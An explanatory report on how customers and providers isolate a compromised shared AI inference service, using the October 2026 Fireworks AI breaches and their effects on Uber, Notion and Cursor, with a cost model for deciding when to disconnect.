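# Cutting off a compromised shared AI inference provider: emergency isolation and restoration

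## What a customer shares with an AI inference provider, and what isolation has to cut

An AI inference provider is a company that runs AI models on its own or rented machines and answers other organisations' requests over an API, an interface through which one program calls another. Inference means running a trained model. Many providers are shared, with thousands of customers sending requests to one service and often to the same graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the computing. *Fireworks AI* (Bordeaux, 2026) profiles one such provider, which started in 2022, served more than 10,000 companies by November 2025 and handled over 40 trillion tokens a day by July 2026. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

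When an intruder gets into a shared AI inference provider, somebody has to isolate it by stopping traffic, credentials and data from passing between the provider and some or all of its customers. Blocking the network connection is not enough, because a customer and its provider share a lot besides requests.

### From the end user to the GPU

For example, a shop with a help chat on its website is the provider's customer, and a person typing into the chat is an end user. When she types "where is my parcel?", the shop's application adds instructions for the model, the conversation so far and probably her name, address and recent orders, so the provider receives more sensitive information than she typed.

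The application may call the provider directly, but many companies send requests through a gateway, which is software that holds the keys for several model providers and chooses where to send each request. The gateway attaches an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer and the account to bill. Holding these keys makes the gateway a valuable target for attackers. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, gives the example of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. One LiteLLM proxy can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Gemini, and may also run with permissions in the company's cloud account.

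At the provider, a front-end server checks the key, a router picks a machine, the model runs, and the answer returns by the same route. Engineers call the systems that carry and answer requests the data plane. The control plane configures the service and manages access to it. It creates and deletes keys, places models on machines and stores customers' settings. The shop's developers use the control plane whenever they log in to the provider's console, but the woman with the missing parcel never uses it.

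Bordeaux describes two kinds of deployment. A serverless deployment draws on shared capacity as requests arrive, while a dedicated deployment reserves GPUs for one customer. In an emergency, a provider can switch off dedicated machines without interrupting other customers. Under either arrangement, the provider often rents hardware owned by another company, the cloud host. The shop has no contract with the cloud host and may not know its name, but an intruder there can still reach the provider. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks AI was breached this way on 24 October 2026.

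### Five connections

Request traffic is the most obvious connection. An attacker who can see it can read prompts and answers, and one who can change it can control what the application receives. Stopping the requests closes this connection to both kinds of attack.

Many customers also issue credentials to the provider. The shop might give it a key to a storage folder so that it can fetch training files, or an account in which to write logs. Anyone who steals such a credential can use it from any machine on the internet to enter the customer's own systems while appearing to be the provider. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, traced the attack on it to an access key it had given Fireworks AI, according to Inc. Russia. Blocking requests to the provider doesn't stop a thief from using such a key, so the customer has to revoke it, which means disabling it in the system that accepts it.

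Secrets stored with the provider look similar, but they give access to accounts at other companies. Suppose the shop runs an evaluation job on the provider's machines that compares its own model with one of Anthropic's. The job needs an Anthropic key, which developers usually supply as an environment variable, a named setting that a program reads when it starts. An attacker who reads that variable can run up charges on the shop's Anthropic account. OpenCode Console, which manages developers' credentials for several AI companies, had a breach of this type on 16 October 2026. Affected users reported charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000 (Global Security Mag, *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges*, 2026).

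Rotating a stored secret means replacing the credential and revoking the old one, but people under pressure tend to do only the first. A developer replaces the value on the platform, and the job looks finished because the application works with the new key. However, the old key still works too. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026), on a breach at the hosting platform of that name, stresses that the customer has to revoke the old key at the company that issued it.

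The customer also keeps data and models with the provider. Customers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The result may be a full set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a shared base model behaves. Bordeaux reports that Cresta, which sells AI for contact centres, runs thousands of adapters on one base model, and that by Fireworks AI's own account 95% of its tokens came from models specialised on customer data. If that figure is right, such a provider normally holds something derived from its customers' data. An attacker gains a copy of the model and the customer's examples, which may include personal records. Da Costa describes one such loss in *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers' License Data Through an AI Vendor*. The provider may also store old requests. Attackers took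 transcripts of Notion AI chats, among other material, from Fireworks AI, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats*. Cutting off new traffic protects none of this stored material, and deleting it helps only if that happens before the theft.

The last connection carries outputs and files from the provider back to the customer. Applications act on model answers, sometimes by running code that the model wrote, and developers download weights, software libraries and container images (packaged programs). A tampered file gives the attacker a foothold inside the customer's systems. On 21 October 2026, for example, somebody uploaded a malicious version of the gateway LiteLLM to PyPI and Docker, two sites from which developers fetch software. Wiz's *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* notes that it contained a program for stealing browser, cloud and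 AI secrets. Cutting every connection did not remove the malicious version from systems where it was already installed.

If the shop blocks its provider at 9:00, an attacker may still be reading the shop's storage folder at 9:05 with the key issued to the provider, running up a bill at Anthropic, copying the fine-tuned model and waiting for a tampered library to start. The dashboard would show zero requests to the provider throughout.

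### Four kinds of compromise

How much of this an attacker can reach depends on what the attacker holds. A stolen customer key gives the narrowest access. It lets the thief send requests as that customer, and that access can be resold. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) relays findings by Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant on "LLMJacking", the running of AI models on someone else's account. One resale service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use. A supplier of that service made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours with stolen keys and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, roughly $2 a call and $2,000 for each minute the keys kept working. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a faster burst, in a case from the security firm CrowdStrike, in which one stolen cloud credential produced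 nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before rate limits took hold.

Revoking the key ends the abuse without disturbing other customers if the thief has no other means of access. In the CrowdStrike case, the attacker could not reach the models at first and raised the account's permissions to gain access. Mandiant also found intruders who had created extra accounts, one of them disguised as a billing tool. Those accounts still work after the original key is revoked.

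An attacker who steals internal credentials from a provider's staff or systems can reach whatever that role is allowed to see, across many customers. The breach at Vercel, a hosting platform, began with Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one employee used. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) explains that the attacker went from that tool to the employee's Google account, and then to customers' environment variables that nobody had marked as sensitive. The attacker did not use the customers' own passwords, so a customer watching its own logins would have seen nothing until somebody used the stolen secrets.

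An attacker can also get code running on an inference server. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that researchers at Wiz uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, broke out of the containers that separate one customer's programs from another's, and reached other customers' models and data. The three companies fixed the flaws, but Ami Luttwak, Wiz's technology chief, argued that containers in general are too weak a barrier between customers. Code running on the server can read requests in memory, where network encryption no longer protects them, and any key stored in the container's settings. AWS (2026) fixed one of its own tools that had left a signing key in the environment variables of model containers, and advised customers to restrict who could write to their model files.

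The worst case is an attacker who controls the provider's control plane. The attacker can then issue fresh keys, redirect traffic, replace a model, switch off logging and perhaps reverse an isolation the provider has just ordered. Decrypted secrets are a warning sign, because the systems able to decrypt them usually sit in the control plane. Railway, another hosting platform, said in October 2026 that intruders may have obtained customers' environment variables, some of them decrypted, according to UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack*. That does not prove the intruders controlled the platform, but it makes it unsafe to assume they did not.

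The table shows how each of the four kinds of compromise typically affects the five connections. The actual reach depends on how each provider assigns permissions.

| Connection | Stolen customer key | Stolen internal credentials | Code on an inference server | Control plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request traffic | Sends requests at the customer's expense | Reads logs, if the role allows | Reads and alters requests on that server | Redirects or records any customer's requests |
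| Credentials issued to the provider | Out of reach | Reads those the role can see | Reads those present on that server | Reads or uses all |
| Secrets stored with the provider | Usually out of reach | Reads those the role can see | Reads those present on that server | Reads all that it can decrypt |
| Data and fine-tuned models | Whatever the key permits | Whatever the role permits | Models loaded there, and storage the server can reach | All |
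| Outputs and files taken back | Out of reach | Tampers only with write access | Alters that server's answers | Replaces models for any customer |

A compromised service may still answer every request correctly and on time, so customers may not notice the problem. They know about an outage within minutes because the service stops answering and the error rate climbs. menow.fr's *Des clés API d'IA utilisées sans autorisation* notes that, when keys are stolen, a working application is not evidence that its credentials are safe from use by others.

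An outage and a compromise can also happen together. Northflank's *Status Page* (2026) for 30 October told customers to "assume all environment variables have been decrypted" and listed major outages in networking, services and jobs. The web app and the API customers use to manage their projects stayed up. A customer who treated this as an ordinary outage would have waited for the services to recover and then carried on with stolen keys. Automatic failover creates the same risk if it switches traffic back as soon as the provider passes a health check, because the check tests whether the service responds, not whether an attacker still has access.

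### Who can cut, and what they trade away

The provider has the most options for cutting access, from disabling one key to shutting down the whole service, but it cannot revoke a secret that another company issued. The customer can revoke such a secret. It can also stop its own requests and withdraw the credentials it gave out, as Uber did when it cut its data connections with Fireworks AI in October 2026. But it cannot remove an intruder from the provider's machines, so neither side can close all five connections alone.

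A gateway or platform between customers and a provider can drop the provider for every application behind it by changing one setting. If the platform is itself the victim, it can ask the companies that issued its customers' keys for help. OpenCode contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The cloud host can disconnect or power down the provider's machines, but it generally can't see the provider's individual customers, so doing this cuts off everyone who depends on that hardware. A government normally can't take any of these steps itself and has to order someone who can.

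Whoever isolates the service has three conflicting aims: to contain the intruder fast, to shut down only part of the service if that is safe, and to keep customers' applications running. Railway prioritized containment and suspended customers' deployments while it investigated, which UA.News says effectively froze their websites and applications.

A partial shutdown, which leaves some customers, models or regions in service, disrupts less service than a full one but depends on knowing where the intruder has been. Suppose a provider with 10,000 customers finds traces of the intruder in 200 accounts and cuts them off. If the intruder also reached 1% of the other 9,800 without leaving a trace, 98 compromised customers stay connected. Spending six hours checking the list before acting would give the intruder six more hours. First assessments also often understate the intruder's reach. Infobae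 reports that Fireworks AI initially said it had no evidence of access to models or training data, but according to UNN, the later investigation found that intruders had reached datasets and partly built models in some cases.

Whether an application keeps working after its provider is cut off depends on what else it can use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a Wiz finding that 42% of organisations depend on a single AI model. This is only a rough guide to how many would have no alternative, because several providers may offer the same open model, and a company that uses ten models may get them all from one provider.

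The problem affected several platforms in the autumn of 2026. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counted nine that had disclosed incidents in October, from Fireworks AI on the 6th to Northflank on the 30th. Wiz later added Brev (owned by Nvidia), Trigger.dev and Chainstack. With kernel.sh and Blacksmith, which reported its incident on 5 November, the total reached at least 14, according to Infobae. Reports of an attack on another platform, RunPod, remained unconfirmed. The list mixes inference providers with application hosts and coding tools, and includes only companies that came forward, so it cannot be used to estimate how often inference providers are compromised. Public reports show a common pattern of attackers searching for stored environment variables, especially those that give access to AI models. Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed stolen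 credentials, while Railway blamed its build systems, Warp an outside vendor and OpenCode a legacy system. Wiz found no common flaw, so there was no single patch to wait for, and each platform had to contain its own intrusion. Zeabur is closing down because of the intrusion it suffered. Nobody has established a single culprit, although three of the companies reported signs of a "swarm" of AI agents.

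## How the Fireworks AI breach reached its customers in 2026

Intruders got into Fireworks AI twice in October 2026. On 6 October the company found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials (the credential breach). On 23 October attackers broke into a cloud host that ran its research machines, and the next day they used that access to reach the machines (the cloud-host breach). Uber, Notion and Cursor lost data. All three then disconnected from Fireworks AI, Uber and Notion within a day of hearing from the company, but the intruders had probably already taken the data.

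Most of the dates come from the companies. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes Fireworks AI's security bulletin, updated on 9 November. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) and UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* report Notion's advisory, and AutoGuide's *Uber Confirms Driver's License Data Exposed By AI Vendor Leak* summarises the notice Uber filed in California. Cursor's 13 November post, *An update on our recent security incident*, is the most detailed account. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* gives the times for 29 October.

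| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks AI finds misuse of its internal credentials | Greig |
| 9 October | Fireworks AI discloses the incident and tells Uber, which cuts its data connections | Infobae, AutoGuide |
| 13 October | Uber concludes that the intruder read datasets containing personal information | AutoGuide |
| 23 October | Attackers hit the cloud host | Greig |
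| 24 October | They reach Fireworks AI's development machines, and Fireworks AI detects them the same day | Infobae |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace serves a tampered extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time | CNA |
| 30 October | Cursor begins notifying affected users | Cursor |
| 1 November | Cursor blocks the last attacker activity it has seen | Cursor |
| 2 November, evening | Fireworks AI tells Notion of the intrusion, which at first seems to involve only synthetic test data | UA.News |
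| 3 November, morning | Notion disconnects and deletes its files at Fireworks AI | UA.News |
| 6 November | Fireworks AI warns Notion that the intruders may have reached real customer data | Greig |
| 8 November | Fireworks AI confirms the final list of affected Notion data | Infobae |
| 9 November | Notion contacts affected customers | Infobae |
| 11 November | Notion revokes its own API keys that it found in the stolen chats | Infobae |

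### Inside Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI's first public account of the credential breach reported access only to the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) still gave that version on 7 November. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that on 9 November the company added account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models. Uber had concluded on 13 October that the intruder had read its datasets, 27 days before Fireworks AI published this fuller account. Fireworks AI says it notified every affected customer directly. Any customer that received no notice and relied on the first bulletin would have underestimated the breach.

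In the cloud-host breach, the attackers ran their own program on Fireworks AI's development machines. Engineers use such machines to build and test software, and customers' live requests don't normally pass through them, but these machines did give access to customer data. Inc. Russia reports that the attackers reached model weights, datasets, billing information and descriptions of customers' resources, and UNN, citing Bloomberg, reports that they took tens of thousands of files. Fireworks AI found no impact on its inference service or its training toolkit. If that holds, the attackers did not reach the request traffic, which is what a customer stops first when it disconnects.

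The company blames a financially motivated group engaged in LLMjacking. Bot Mutiny could not verify this, and no known group has claimed the theft.

It is unclear whether Fireworks AI restricted service to any customer. The company revoked and replaced credentials and service accounts (logins that programs use), removed excess privileges and made it harder to create new credentials, according to Cybernews' *Uber data breach exposes thousands of drivers’ licenses*. AutoGuide adds that it "isolated affected network pathways", which could refer to a link inside the company or to a customer's connection. Neither outlet describes a suspension like the one Railway imposed on its customers. Every disconnection with a known date was the customer's decision. Fireworks AI had a reason to keep the service running if inference was unaffected, though its first assessment of the credential breach had already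 proved too optimistic.

### Uber

Uber kept datasets in an account on Fireworks AI's platform. Fireworks AI's internal credentials could open that account, so the intruder didn't need Uber's password or API key. The breach therefore reached Uber through the data it stored with Fireworks AI.

Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to its environment at Fireworks AI, but they did not go off because the intruder was using the provider's own credentials, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*, which relays TechCrunch. The credentials made the intruder look like authorised Fireworks AI staff. An alert on any bulk reading of driver records, whoever did it, might have worked better, but Fireworks AI would have had to log its own staff's access and show customers the log in real time.

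Fireworks AI told Uber about the misuse on 9 October, three days after finding it, and Uber immediately cut its data connections. The intruder may have copied the records before then, but AutoGuide gives no date for the copying. AutoGuide's staff wrote the summary with AI and then edited it, so it should be treated with some caution, but UA.News and Cybernews give the same date for the notice.

The stolen records contained names, addresses, dates of birth and driver's licence numbers. The first state notices covered 7,870 people in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island. A later filing in Oregon put the total number of people notified at 149,346. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) reported the larger figure by 17 November.

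The cloud-host breach could not have caused the loss that Uber reported, because Uber heard about that loss on 9 October, two weeks before anyone attacked the cloud host. Inc. Russia nevertheless attributes Uber's loss to the breach.

### Notion

Notion makes an online workspace for notes and documents. It used Fireworks AI to run open-weight models (whose weights anyone may download) inside its product and to classify people's conversations with its assistant, Notion AI. The classifications fed a feature called Insights, which shows administrators how their teams use AI. The attackers took transcripts that Notion had sent for Insights, so here too the breach reached the customer through stored data.

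Fireworks AI had agreed in its contract with Notion not to retain the data, but Notion's investigation found that the endpoint it used (the address to which it sent requests) had retained those transcripts, according to HeadTopics' *Notion AIデータ漏洩で法人向けZDRプランでもリスク*. Fireworks AI maintains that its services that keep nothing by default were unaffected, and has not said how Notion's endpoint relates to them. Anyone at Notion who planned for an emergency from the contract alone would have concluded that Fireworks AI had no Notion data to delete.

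The first notice, on the evening of 2 November, concerned a small dataset that seemed to be synthetic (made-up records for testing). Notion still disconnected from Fireworks AI the next morning and deleted everything it had stored there. It later switched off Insights while it investigated. The warning about real customer data came on 6 November, and the final list on 8 November.

Notion says the theft affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces. For most of them, the transcripts don't include the author's name or a workspace identifier, and they leave out the results of any tools the assistant used. But they contain whatever people typed, including any passwords and API keys, and a thief can use a key without knowing who typed it. Disconnecting on 3 November did not disable any of these keys. Notion revoked the Notion keys it found on 11 November and warned the companies that had issued other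 keys the next day, according to Thomas, in *Notion AI*.

### Cursor

Cursor had given Fireworks AI a read-only access key to a bucket, a folder in cloud storage that Cursor used to share training data. Anyone who held the key could copy the files but not change them.

Copying the bucket's contents was enough to get the attacker into Cursor's other systems. The bucket held traces, records of what Cursor's coding agent did in past sessions. Most dated from 2025 and came from people who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train on them. A few contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to enter several online business tools that Cursor uses, and found archived source code, support emails and more credentials, some of which users had sent to Cursor's support team. With a credential from this internal material, the attacker got into the cache of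 ready copies from which Cursor serves extensions for its editor. On 29 October the attacker put tampered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in that cache.

According to Cursor, fewer than 0.05% of users had traces in the bucket and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed there. These percentages describe the direct loss well but understate the danger, because the attacker needed only a few working credentials to gain further access.

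Cursor detected the intruder through its own monitoring. It deactivated the Fireworks AI key, began revoking and replacing other credentials, and temporarily disabled services "well beyond what the evidence required", which interrupted some features of its product. It also moved all its inference to other providers, though it says the attacker had not reached live requests. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* concludes that the attackers already had a credential that could publish extensions when Cursor revoked the key. Cursor describes the events in that order but doesn't date the revocation, so this conclusion is likely but not established. If it is right, the intruder no longer depended on Fireworks AI by the time Cursor cut it off, and doing so came too late to stop the attack.

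The tampered extension was available for 11 hours and 8 minutes, and at most 5,000 users received it. It tried to collect details of each machine and set up remote access for the attacker. Cursor says that a necessary step would have failed on most machines because it required administrator rights. The company removed the extension and closed the whole marketplace. It then checked that the other extensions were authentic, rebuilt the marketplace and reopened it by 30 October. Open VSX, the registry that supplies Cursor's extensions, never held the malicious version, so automatically comparing the cache with the registry could have caught the swap.

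Which breach exposed the key remains unsettled. Greig's account of the bulletin mentions stolen secrets only for the credential breach, and the intruder in that breach was reading environment variables, a common place to keep such a key. But UNN reports that Fireworks AI named Cursor among the partners it was helping after the cloud-host breach, and a key to training data could easily have been on a development machine. In that case, the attacker would have had five days, from 24 to 29 October, to get from the bucket to the marketplace, which is short but possible. On 20 November, Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, traced the incident to a stolen Fireworks AI key without settling which intrusion had exposed it.

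### Where the time went

Based on the dates, Notion's transcripts seem to have been taken in the cloud-host breach. Fireworks AI detected that breach on 24 October and told Notion nine days later, on the evening of 2 November. Notion took roughly another half a day to disconnect. Disconnecting as soon as the message arrived would have shortened the total delay of nine and a half days by about 5%. If the transcripts were taken in this breach, it would not have protected them, because they had probably been taken on the first day.

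The nine-day figure depends on an inference. UA.News describes Notion's loss in the same words that Fireworks AI used for the credential breach. If the transcripts were taken during that breach, the delay before notice was at least 27 days, and Notion's half-day would matter even less.

Uber's figures are similar but smaller. Fireworks AI notified Uber three days after discovering the misuse, and Uber disconnected the same day. The delay may not have exposed any more of Uber's data. If Fireworks AI disabled the stolen credentials as soon as it found the misuse, the intruder lost access to that data on 6 October. In that case, a message that afternoon would have let Uber warn its drivers sooner but would not have protected their records.

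Earlier notice could have done much to protect the keys that people had pasted into Notion AI. Wiz tracked two keys stolen through one of the other platforms or Fireworks AI itself (it does not say which), and Infobae relays the timings. Somebody tested each key about 30 minutes after it was stolen. Heavy use began on the fourth day for one key, with 800,000 calls in 30 hours, and after seven days for the other, with 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. The use of both keys cost more than $100,000 in total at list prices.

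Eighteen days after the cloud-host breach, Notion revoked the keys it had issued. The table shows when Notion would have revoked them if Fireworks AI had written to it on 24 October and Notion had taken the same nine days from first notice to revocation. Three of those nine days came after the final list.

| What Fireworks AI sends, and when | Notion revokes the keys | Days after the theft |
|---|---|---|
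| First notice on 2 November, final list on 8 November (what happened) | 11 November | 18 |
| First notice on 24 October, final list six days later | 2 November | 9 |
| Final list on 24 October | 27 October | 3 |

Only the timing in the last row would have been early enough to stop the thieves in both of Wiz's cases. Sending the vague first message nine days earlier would still have left the keys working on day seven. Two cases are a small sample, and keys buried in chat transcripts take longer to find than keys in a settings file, so Notion's customers may have had more time than these cases imply. The comparison still suggests that an early message needs to tell customers what to revoke.

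No provider is likely to have a final list on the first day. Fireworks AI needed 15 days to produce one for Notion. But it could have sent an earlier list of all the Notion data that the compromised machines could reach, and Notion could have treated all of it as stolen. Some of the resulting work would have been unnecessary, but searching transcripts for keys and revoking any that turn up is a small burden compared with a million fraudulent calls.

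Cursor's key was already read-only, which did not help, but limiting where it could be used might have. Cursor has since tightened network restrictions so that, where possible, a stolen credential won't work outside its intended location. Such a rule would have stopped a thief from using the key on their own computer. If the rule accepted requests from Fireworks AI's machines, however, it would not have stopped a thief who was running programs on them, as the attackers did on 24 October. Removing credentials from the traces before sharing them looks safer, because the attacker's path into Cursor's business tools began with those credentials, whichever breach exposed the key.

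Uber could restrict less of the access itself, because the credentials belonged to Fireworks AI. It could have kept fewer drivers' records on the platform, or stored them without licence numbers if the job didn't need them.

A faster response by a customer would have mattered in one place, Cursor's extension marketplace. If requests for the tampered extension arrived evenly, the marketplace served it to at most about 450 users an hour, so removing it after one hour would have spared some 4,500 of the 5,000. The actual number spared is uncertain because traffic was probably lighter before dawn in California, but it would have been large. Cursor controlled the marketplace itself, so disconnecting from Fireworks AI faster would not have removed the extension.

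Customers could also have disconnected earlier, when Fireworks AI disclosed the credential breach on 9 October. Notion stayed connected for another 25 days. If it had left and deleted its files on 9 October, its transcripts might have been gone when the attackers reached the development machines 15 days later. But Fireworks AI had kept data it had promised not to keep, so a deletion request might have missed some copies. Cursor could have withdrawn its key the same day. If the cloud-host breach was the one that exposed the key, replacing it would not have been enough, because the attackers could have found the new key on 24 October. However, on 9 October the public evidence showed only that environment variables had been stolen from a limited number of accounts. A customer that disconnected then would have given up a working service over a breach that, as far as it knew, had not touched its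 data.

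## Deciding whether to cut off a provider before the facts are known

When a provider first reports a breach, a customer usually can't tell whether the intruder has reached the customer's connection. Disconnecting may interrupt a working service unnecessarily, while waiting may let a theft continue. The customer can still choose sensibly by comparing how much harm each mistake would do.

### The break-even probability

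Let p be the probability that an intruder is abusing the connection, H the hourly loss if so, C the hourly cost of running without the provider, S the one-off cost of switching away and back, and T the hours until the doubt is resolved. Staying connected costs p × H × T on average. Cutting costs C × T + S, whether or not there was an intruder. Cutting is therefore cheaper when

p > (C + S/T) / H

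Suppose abuse would cost a company $200,000 an hour, running without the provider costs $8,000 an hour, and switching costs $50,000. If the uncertainty will last 24 hours, the company should cut off the provider when p exceeds about 5%. If it will last two hours, the threshold rises to 16.5%, because the company pays the same $50,000 to avoid a much shorter exposure. If a phone call would resolve it in half an hour, the threshold is 54%, so the company should usually call first.

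The formula assumes that losses build up at a constant rate and that a cut stops all further harm. Stopping requests alone may not stop all of it, since a thief may already hold the customer's keys. If the cut prevents only a quarter of the harm, the company should enter a quarter of H, and the 24-hour threshold rises to about 20%.

The formula also makes waiting look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out the S that a company must still pay if it waits and then learns that the intrusion is real. Including it lowers the two-hour threshold from 16.5% to 14.7% and barely changes the 24-hour one. A company that counts only its own costs will also favour waiting too much, because its end users bear part of the harm when somebody steals their records.

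### Estimating the probability and the delay

The doubt often lasts for days. Notion waited six days between its first notice and the final list of stolen data. Setting T to six days in the example gives a threshold of just over 4%. Providers can be slow even with full access to their own machines. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) dates the first exploit at the hosting platform Railway to 07:28 UTC on 20 October. Engineers noticed the intruder at 13:58, and the intruder's access ended more than 19 hours later, at 09:24 the next day.

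The share of customers affected in similar breaches gives a starting point for p. At Railway, the intruder obtained and decrypted stored variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, about 100,000 of them. A customer that knew only this would put its own risk below 2%, too low to justify a full cut in the example. However, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, the intruder searched for variables whose names matched AI provider keys and favoured customers with many stored variables. A customer with such keys and many stored variables should have assumed a higher p.

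Evidence from the customer's own systems can change the estimate much more. Suppose the customer starts with an estimate of 1.85% and then finds an unexplained read of a storage folder, made with the key it issued to the provider. If such a read turns up in half of real intrusions and in 1% of cases without one, the probability of an intrusion rises to about 49%. Those two rates are invented, but the calculation shows why one odd event in the customer's own logs can matter more than a public announcement.

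Official guidance supports acting on estimates like these. The US standards agency NIST recommends using both "known and assumed" characteristics of the activity to judge whether an incident has occurred, while taking known false positives into account (*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*, SP 800-61, revised April 2025).

### When the data may already be gone

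A constant hourly loss is a reasonable description of fraudulent model calls, which cost more the longer they continue. It describes data theft badly, because an intruder may copy a whole dataset once, early on. Let L be the loss from that theft and λ (lambda) the hourly rate at which it happens, so that λ = 0.5 means a wait of two hours on average. The chance that the theft happens within T hours is 1 − e^(−λT). If the customer cuts the connection as soon as the intruder arrives, the expected loss it avoids is

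p × L × (1 − e^(−λT))

Customers rarely act that early. If the intruder has already been inside for A hours, the data is still safe with probability e^(−λA), and the avoidable loss is multiplied by that probability. The table uses another invented example, with p = 10%, L = $5 million, λ = 0.5 and T = 24. Cutting off the provider for 24 hours still costs $242,000.

| Hours the intruder has already been inside | Expected data loss that a cut still prevents |
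|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 |
| 1 | $303,000 |
| 2 | $184,000 |
| 6.5 (the time before Railway noticed) | $19,000 |
| 24 | About $3 |

On these figures, protecting stored data justifies a full cut for only about the first hour and a half. A full cut may not be worthwhile against a slow thief either. With λ = 0.01 and a delay of 6.5 hours, it prevents about $100,000 of expected loss, because the thief probably won't act within the next day. Pausing uploads and withdrawing the provider's storage key may still be worthwhile, because they cost much less than moving live traffic.

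An intruder who can read traffic gets new data with every prompt, so the loss from new requests continues hour by hour and belongs in H.

Stolen credentials also remain dangerous long after the theft. If a thief copies a key in the second hour of an incident, revoking it on the third day may still prevent almost all of its misuse, even if it is too late to save any data.

### How soon thieves use stolen keys

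Wiz traced two stolen keys. Thieves tested both within 30 minutes, then waited days before using them heavily. Read and McCarthy report that both keys had previously been used heavily from the machines of a platform that was later breached. The thieves tested them during a one-minute sweep of several organisations' keys, sending a single model request for each from a home internet address. A small program then kept checking the two keys about a minute apart, making 14 to 120 calls a day.

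On the fourth day, the thieves sent one call to each of many models to find out which ones the first key could access. A few hours later, a script listed the account's usage limits, and 22 seconds later heavy traffic started on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The traffic ended when the company dealt with the key. About 90% of the 800,000 calls succeeded. The thieves spread the calls across Amazon's regions, so rate limits blocked only about 6%.

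The other key had restrictions, but Infobae reports that it appeared after seven days in what looked like a resale pool. A single address made the 1.7 million calls, and more than a million succeeded.

Wiz chose these two cases as examples and has not named the breached platform. The 30-minute figure depends on when that platform believes the theft took place. A customer shouldn't assume that it has four days, because other thieves have moved faster. Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which attackers put stolen credentials into a resale service within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone contained them. Those credentials had been exposed by accident, so the thieves may have had fewer to sort through.

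The cost of misuse varies as widely as the timing. Wiz's two cases together cost over $100,000 across 43 hours of heavy use, or at least $2,300 an hour, while the Mandiant case with nearly $1 million in charges cost about $125,000 an hour. At the lower rate, moving traffic would be a poor choice even if it stopped the fraud, because running without the provider costs $8,000 an hour. Revoking a key is much easier to justify. If it costs $1,000 in staff time and disruption (an invented figure) and prevents the $50,000 average loss in Wiz's cases, it is worthwhile when the probability of misuse is above 2%.

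The average loss may be far lower for small customers. iTnews reports that Railway estimated the misuse of stolen AI keys at $740,000, or about $7 for each affected workspace. Many of those workspaces probably held no valuable AI key, early revocations may have kept the total down, and the figure leaves out other kinds of loss. Still, it suggests starting with keys that have high spending limits if a customer can't replace all of them at once. Refunds are too uncertain to include in the calculation. Amazon and Google had begun refunding Railway's customers, but OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, was enforcing its no-refund policy. Railway promised to cover what the AI providers would not.

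Customers may be able to catch the theft from the early test calls, before the bill arrives. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a group that kept its test requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. An alert based on volume would miss such requests, but one based on location could work. If only the provider's machines normally use a key, a single call from a home IP address is strong evidence of theft. Once a script starts listing usage limits, a person can't respond within 22 seconds, so software would have to disable the key.

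### Matching the response to the signal

The table lists the cheapest response first. The response to a stronger signal includes the earlier responses as well. The time limits are suggestions, which a company should adjust to its own costs.

| Signal | Response | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider says an intruder may have read stored secrets, or somebody uses a key from an unfamiliar place | Revoke the key at the company that issued it, and replace it | On-call engineer, or software for a clear match |
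| The provider reports misuse of internal credentials or stolen datasets, even if it has not named the customers affected | Suspend uploads, log sharing and training jobs, and withdraw the provider's access to storage | On-call engineer |
| The provider finds an intruder on its inference servers, or can't say within two hours whether live requests are safe | Move traffic to the fallback | Incident lead, or the on-call engineer after 15 minutes without an answer |
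| The provider's identity does something unexplained in the customer's systems, a file from the provider proves tampered with, or an intruder controls the provider's control plane | Sever everything: traffic, credentials, data transfers and downloads | On-call engineer, who informs management at once |

Railway acted on partial information on 21 October. Its first analysis suggested that the breach might affect only some users, but Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, urged all users to replace every stored variable and said that Railway had told AI providers to revoke all keys proactively. Customers could not release new versions until Railway restored builds, and this may have made it harder to start using replacement keys. A customer therefore needs to know how it will install a new key if the usual system is down.

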